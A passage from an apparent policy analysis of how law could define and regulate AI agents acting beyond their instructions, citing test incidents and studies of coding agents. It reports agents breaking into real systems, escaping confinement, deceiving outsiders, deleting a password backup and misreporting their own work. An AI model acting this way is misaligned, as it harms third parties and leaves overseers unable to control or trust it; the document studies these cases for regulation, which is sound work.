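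Almost all of the delay was in detection. The security team ended every run within about an hour of receiving an alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no system designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. People working at an ordinary pace therefore stopped the worst outcomes, though the institute considers the margin narrow in several cases.

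Speed is also equally a problem when a criminal is behind the agents. The criminal in the last section who started an attack and went to bed had 31 victims by morning, and the harm to them would have been the same if the agents had acted on their own. Speed and numbers support a duty to monitor agents in real time and to be able to stop them, but they give no reason to make that duty depend on who wanted the attack.

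### The same loss for the victim

The wholesaler loses its price list in all four break-ins. It must pay for the same repairs and notify the same customers, and it may never find out whether anyone at the retail chain ordered the break-in. If the law offers it more in one case than in another, it has a legitimate complaint.

This argument is very strong for compensation but weaker for prevention, because different causes have different remedies. After a plane crash, an airline would search luggage if the cause was a bomb and inspect wings if the cause was a cracked wing, even though the passengers suffered the same fate. Similarly, a developer should look at how it screens customers if a user ordered an agent to carry out a break-in, and at how it trains and confines its agents if the agent broke in as a shortcut. If an incident report omitted the cause, the regulator could not tell which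 of these had gone wrong. But a report can state the cause even if the duty to report does not depend on it.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

No clear line divides a tool from an agent that acts on its own, and how closely people supervise the same agent can change within a day. Any legal boundary will therefore treat some nearly identical cases differently.

Many laws have to set a limit on something that varies by degree. Legislatures set a blood alcohol limit for drivers, for example, even though people become drunk gradually. A similar limit for autonomy would be harder to set because there is no test that measures it the way a blood test measures alcohol.

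Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, suggest one way to be more exact. They studied agents that write and run software and defined an "overeager" action by two conditions: nobody authorised it, and it either changed something or read something sensitive. In slightly simplified symbols, an action *a* is overeager if

*a* ∉ *A* and (*W* ≠ ∅ or *R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

where *A* is the set of actions that the user's request authorised, expressly or by implication, *W* is whatever the action changed, *R* is whatever it read, and *S* is a list of sensitive places drawn up in advance. This is a request test with a threshold for consequences. It does not ask how autonomous the agent was or how closely anyone was watching.

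The difficulty now is specifying *A*. The researchers could do this because they had written the tasks, but a real manager who asks for a price comparison leaves most of the boundaries unstated. The results suggest that stating the boundaries matters. When the instructions included a passage stating what the user had consented to, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took overeager actions in none of the paired test cases. When the researchers deleted that passage and changed nothing else, the rate rose to 17.1%.

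They caution that an agent given a list of limits may just be matching its actions to the text, so a score of zero does not show good judgement about dangers the list omits. The finding is still useful to legislators. Requiring companies to write down what their agents may do would probably reduce overreach, and it would also give courts something to compare an agent's conduct with.

### Choices that people made

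Even when an AI agent does something no one requested, people chose its task, its access and its safeguards. If companies can describe a break-in as something their AI decided to do, the public may overlook those choices.

The incidents of summer 2026 give this objection a good deal of support. The UK institute acknowledges that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had left the internet open and the filters off, and had misconfigured some of the instructions, which led agents to believe wrongly that they could not finish without exceeding the exercise's scope. In the incident at Irregular, which resembled Anthropic's three, the testers had wrongly told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI attributes the access to a misconfiguration, not to an escape by the model.

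Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents with up to six underlying models and found that product design mattered more than the choice of model. In one product, which asks the user before continuing, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the three more permissive products, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. It would be odd to attribute that difference to the model's own will, since people decided whether each product would stop and ask.

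*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a 2026 essay by Archer with Nobel Suhendra, objects to the idea of AI autonomy on philosophical grounds. It argues that language models, unlike people, can't step back from a plan that keeps failing and ask whether it still makes sense. It says they extend a plan that others have set in motion, and so can't take responsibility for it. The essay therefore attributes apparent rebellion to a limit on how general their intelligence is. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly resists treating AI as "akin to a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity".

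Even if Archer is right that no model can be responsible for a plan, and responsibility therefore belongs to people, the law can still have special rules for autonomous conduct. A dam has no intentions, but the law can impose duties on its owner that it doesn't impose on the owner of a pond. A statute that requires a developer to contain its agents does not excuse the developer, and California already bars defendants in civil cases from blaming the AI. A statute with a supervision test is more likely to provide an excuse, because a company may escape a duty by showing that an employee was nominally in charge.

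Human choices also don't fully explain what happened at the UK institute. Some agents exceeded the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to finish properly. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did so in 44 runs combined. The comparison is imperfect because the faulty instructions may not have affected every model equally, but it suggests that the same human choices can lead to quite different conduct from different models.

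### Whether misuse deserves the attention more

Legislators have limited time, and most of the serious harm involving AI so far seems to have come from people misusing it. Wei and Heim's opening examples include a $25.6 million scam, help in planning attacks with explosives, and election disinformation, but also an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. That balance is probably about right, although examples can't show how common each kind of harm is. The UK institute found no evidence of real harm from its agents' actions, and nobody was injured in the Hugging Face breach.

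One answer to opponents is that the evidence has changed since 2024, when they could call the danger from models acting alone hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues now describe once-hypothetical risks as serious, documented concerns, and expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. After the disclosures about hacking tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. The change is modest, but a company has little to gain by exaggerating the danger of its own product in this way.

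California's legislators had to choose between acting early and waiting when they considered SB 53. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared. That is a reason to start with cheap measures. Requiring a company to report an AI system's escape costs little and leaves a legislature free to spend most of its effort on fraud. Expensive duties would need better evidence that they prevent more harm than spending the same money elsewhere would.

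In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat AI as a transformative technology but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment (making models behave as people intend) is only one. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

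This position applies whether the harm comes from misuse or from autonomous conduct. Resilience means that society can withstand an attack or recover from it, and a wholesaler with sound backups and up-to-date software is better protected against both criminals and wayward AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case relying on a few developers to control their models will not be enough. The UK institute likewise recommends standard security practices as the most effective response for outside organisations.

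Resilience does less to address problems inside a developer. The wholesaler can improve its locks, but it can't require a developer to repair a test environment. It also can't prepare well for a kind of attack that the developer has seen but not disclosed. A reporting duty could therefore help make resilience possible.

### Trivial departures and swamped regulators

AI agents often depart from their instructions, usually in ways that only annoy people. If every departure had to be reported, a regulator might never find the important ones.

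Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, provide the best measure of how common this is. They collected records of 20,574 real sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, from 1,639 projects, mostly between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find every point where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and then to check each finding against the record, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

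In 38.3% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit rule that the developer set. In one, the developer wanted a minimal change to a database, but the agent expanded it into a much larger project. In 10.2%, the agent went beyond the request. An episode could fall into both groups. About 27% involved a plausible misreading of what the developer wanted, often because the request was vague. In 90.5% of all episodes, the result was wasted effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage to a system.

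These percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, and there were 0.78 episodes per session on average. If a company's agents handled a million similar sessions a day, it would have about 780,000 episodes to report, including some 300,000 that involved a broken rule, and no regulator could read that many.

The study has two weaknesses that matter for the law. The language model agreed with the experts on the severity of the damage only 64% of the time, so the 90.5% figure is rather uncertain. More importantly, the study counted an episode only if the developer objected, so it would miss an agent that broke a rule unnoticed or in a way that pleased its user. It would miss the shortcut break-in, for example, because the manager receives an accurate price comparison and has no reason to complain.

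The amount of data also doesn't determine how many reports a law would produce, since no statute now in force makes every departure reportable. SB 1047's increased-risk condition would have excluded almost all of these episodes, and the much broader 2025 Senate bill has no reporting duty. The risk of overwhelming a regulator is therefore a reason to include a threshold, and it counts against a request test only if the law lacks one.

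### How often agents exceed their instructions

Tang and colleagues examined ordinary work, where the worst cases are rare and easy to miss. Qu and colleagues instead built 500 harmless tasks in which an agent could do too much. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

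The researchers recorded every file the agents changed and every command they ran across about 7,500 runs, so they did not depend on user complaints. The rates of overstepping they found, up to 27.7%, are a poor guide to ordinary use. They included a task only if a script written to be reckless set off more of the task's traps than one written to be cautious, which excluded the many everyday tasks where there is nothing to overstep. They also ran the agents without permission checks that a user could have turned on.

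The UK institute's figures concern the most serious conduct of the three and come from the narrowest setting.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 real coding sessions | Departures that drew an objection from the user | 16,118 episodes, 10.2% of them involving actions beyond the request |
| Qu and colleagues | About 7,500 runs of 500 harmless tasks designed to reveal overreach | Unauthorised changes, and unauthorised reading of sensitive files | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model |
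| AISI | 122 runs of one hacking exercise, with filters off and the internet open | Unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | 10 runs, or 8% |

Nobody should average these results. They measure different behaviour, and the differences between them mostly reflect what the researchers set out to find.

Developers have published few rates of their own. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* cites Anthropic's finding that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview attempted destructive actions in 0.3% of the cases examined. At that rate, there would be 3,000 attempts in a million cases. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Anthropic chose the cases, since a sample of risky situations would give a much higher figure than a sample of everything the model did. OpenAI's six reports from September show that certain things happened, but they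 can't be turned into a rate because there is no total to divide them by.

The trend is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues found that episodes became less common over time, but a growing share involved agents breaking rules or reporting their own work inaccurately. Rule-breaking made up 49% of episodes with command-line agents and 32% with agents built into a code editor, and the damage from command-line agents more often spread beyond the immediate task. A regulator who looked only at the falling total could miss the shift toward more worrying failures.

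### What tests without safeguards can show

Testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, since a filter that stopped every attack would keep them from learning this. OpenAI says that such tests measure underlying capability, not how models ordinarily behave in public use.

Tests at the UK institute show that a model can keep deceiving real people without being instructed to. The institute describes this behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

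There are several reasons not to treat the 8% as a rate for ordinary use:

- **The setting was unusual.** The agents had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no hacking filters. Few customers give an agent all three.
- **Some tasks seemed impossible.** The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods.
- **The agents may have thought it was fiction.** The institute can't yet tell when they understood that their actions were real. An agent that believes it is attacking an imaginary person may behave differently towards a real one.
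- **The runs were not independent.** Later agents found accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential left by another company's model. One agent's conduct could therefore produce several of the ten runs, much as one sick passenger can account for several cases of flu.

Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it in 122 runs is only about 1.2%, yet a million tasks a day would produce around 100 cases. The institute reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but the institute had not expected the activity in its own tests either, and it is now auditing old tests for behaviour it may have overlooked.

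These limits matter much less for a law about testing. Evaluators of frontier models had commonly removed filters and allowed internet access, and the institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. Its results are therefore a good guide to what can happen in a laboratory, though not to a retail chain's price comparison. They are better evidence for rules on how developers and testers contain their experiments than for rules on agents that the public uses.

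### Whether a duty to report would discourage honest tests

Fines that discourage companies from reporting dangerous behaviour could also discourage them from testing for it. If finding such behaviour means a report, bad publicity and perhaps a fine, a company has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching old logs that no law required it to search.

The incidents have already discouraged testing. Irregular paused its evaluations, and the UK institute stopped the related runs and cut off internal access to the most capable models. If only careless testers continue, regulators will know less and the public will be no safer.

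A legislature can reduce this problem without giving up on reports. Wei and Heim suggest running separate reporting systems for learning and for accountability. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and mechanics. An AI regulator could similarly accept confidential reports of near misses and agree not to penalise a company for what it discloses in them. The company would remain liable for actual harm. A duty to monitor would also help, because a developer could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

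Exempting all tests would protect testers but go much too far, because the known incidents happened during tests. A better exemption would cover only the behavior a test was designed to provoke and leave everything else reportable. California's deception clause can be read this way, but it applies only to deception.

### Rules triggered by harm

A legislature could avoid defining autonomy by writing rules about results. Wei and Heim's definition of an incident, which covers harm events and near misses, works this way. The deleted database and the false battery rebate would both qualify, regardless of what anyone had requested or how closely the employee was watching.

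A harm trigger does everything a wholesaler seeking compensation could want. It also works well for reporting serious damage, as in the EU's list of serious incidents. It works less well for early warning. A law that covers only actual harm would not count the model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing. If the law also covers near misses, someone has to decide what could have happened. Almost any mistake could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, and an agent that escaped for nine days might have done a great deal of harm or none. To judge how close the escape came to disaster, a regulator would want to know whether the model got out by accident or worked around its restrictions. Autonomy would therefore still be a question of fact for the regulator, even though the statute no longer used the word.

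### Rules triggered by capability

A capability rule applies once a model is able to do something dangerous, whether or not it has done it. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI sets measurable capability thresholds and promises not to deploy a model that reaches one without first building sufficient safeguards. The California committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to publish such thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them.

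Unlike a definition of autonomous conduct, a rule based on a model's capabilities can apply before anything goes wrong, and a laboratory can test whether a model has those capabilities. One threshold can cover both misuse and autonomous conduct, because a model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts unasked.

But capability is only part of the danger. The model that overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another had the same underlying abilities in both, so a threshold based on the model alone would have treated the two products alike. A capability rule would also need to cover how companies deploy a model and what they let it access. Even then, regulators would learn little from it about how the model behaves when a login blocks it.

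OpenAI's promise also concerns deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running as part of a test. A company has to run a model to measure what it can do, so the most dangerous period may come before anyone knows the model has crossed a threshold. The company would have to contain the model strictly from the start and loosen the restrictions only when the results justified it.

A capability rule can still require a definition of autonomy. The July draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capability" partly as the capacity to commit certain crimes "with limited human intervention". This moved the supervision test into the definition of a capability, where it was somewhat easier to apply, because a tester can decide in advance how much help to give a model, whereas a court has to reconstruct how much supervision there was after something has gone wrong.

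### Rules triggered by crossing a boundary

A rule can cover some events without requiring anyone to determine what a model intended, such as a model leaving the environment its developer confined it to or entering someone else's computer without permission. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 partly takes this approach, since it refers to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three intrusions and a model's attack on a website in Irregular's test, even though the models in some of these cases apparently believed they were still inside an exercise.

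A rule about crossing boundaries would work only if somebody had set the boundaries. The agents at the UK institute had permission to use the internet, and none tried to break out of its test environment. A rule limited to escapes would therefore have missed the deception there, which was the most striking of the summer. According to OpenAI, the institute's instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. A developer could avoid reports by leaving its instructions equally vague. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to state the limits of a test before they start it. It would also have to treat any attempt to deceive or attack an outsider as crossing a boundary, unless that person had agreed to take part.

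A boundary rule would not cover the false battery rebate, because the sales agent talked only to customers it was supposed to talk to. Fraud and consumer protection law would have to deal with that case. The rule would also treat a break-in the same way whether or not someone requested it, since either way the model enters the wholesaler's computers. That may be an advantage for the duty to report, because the developer could notify the state of the break-in within days, and investigators could take longer to find out whether anyone had requested it.
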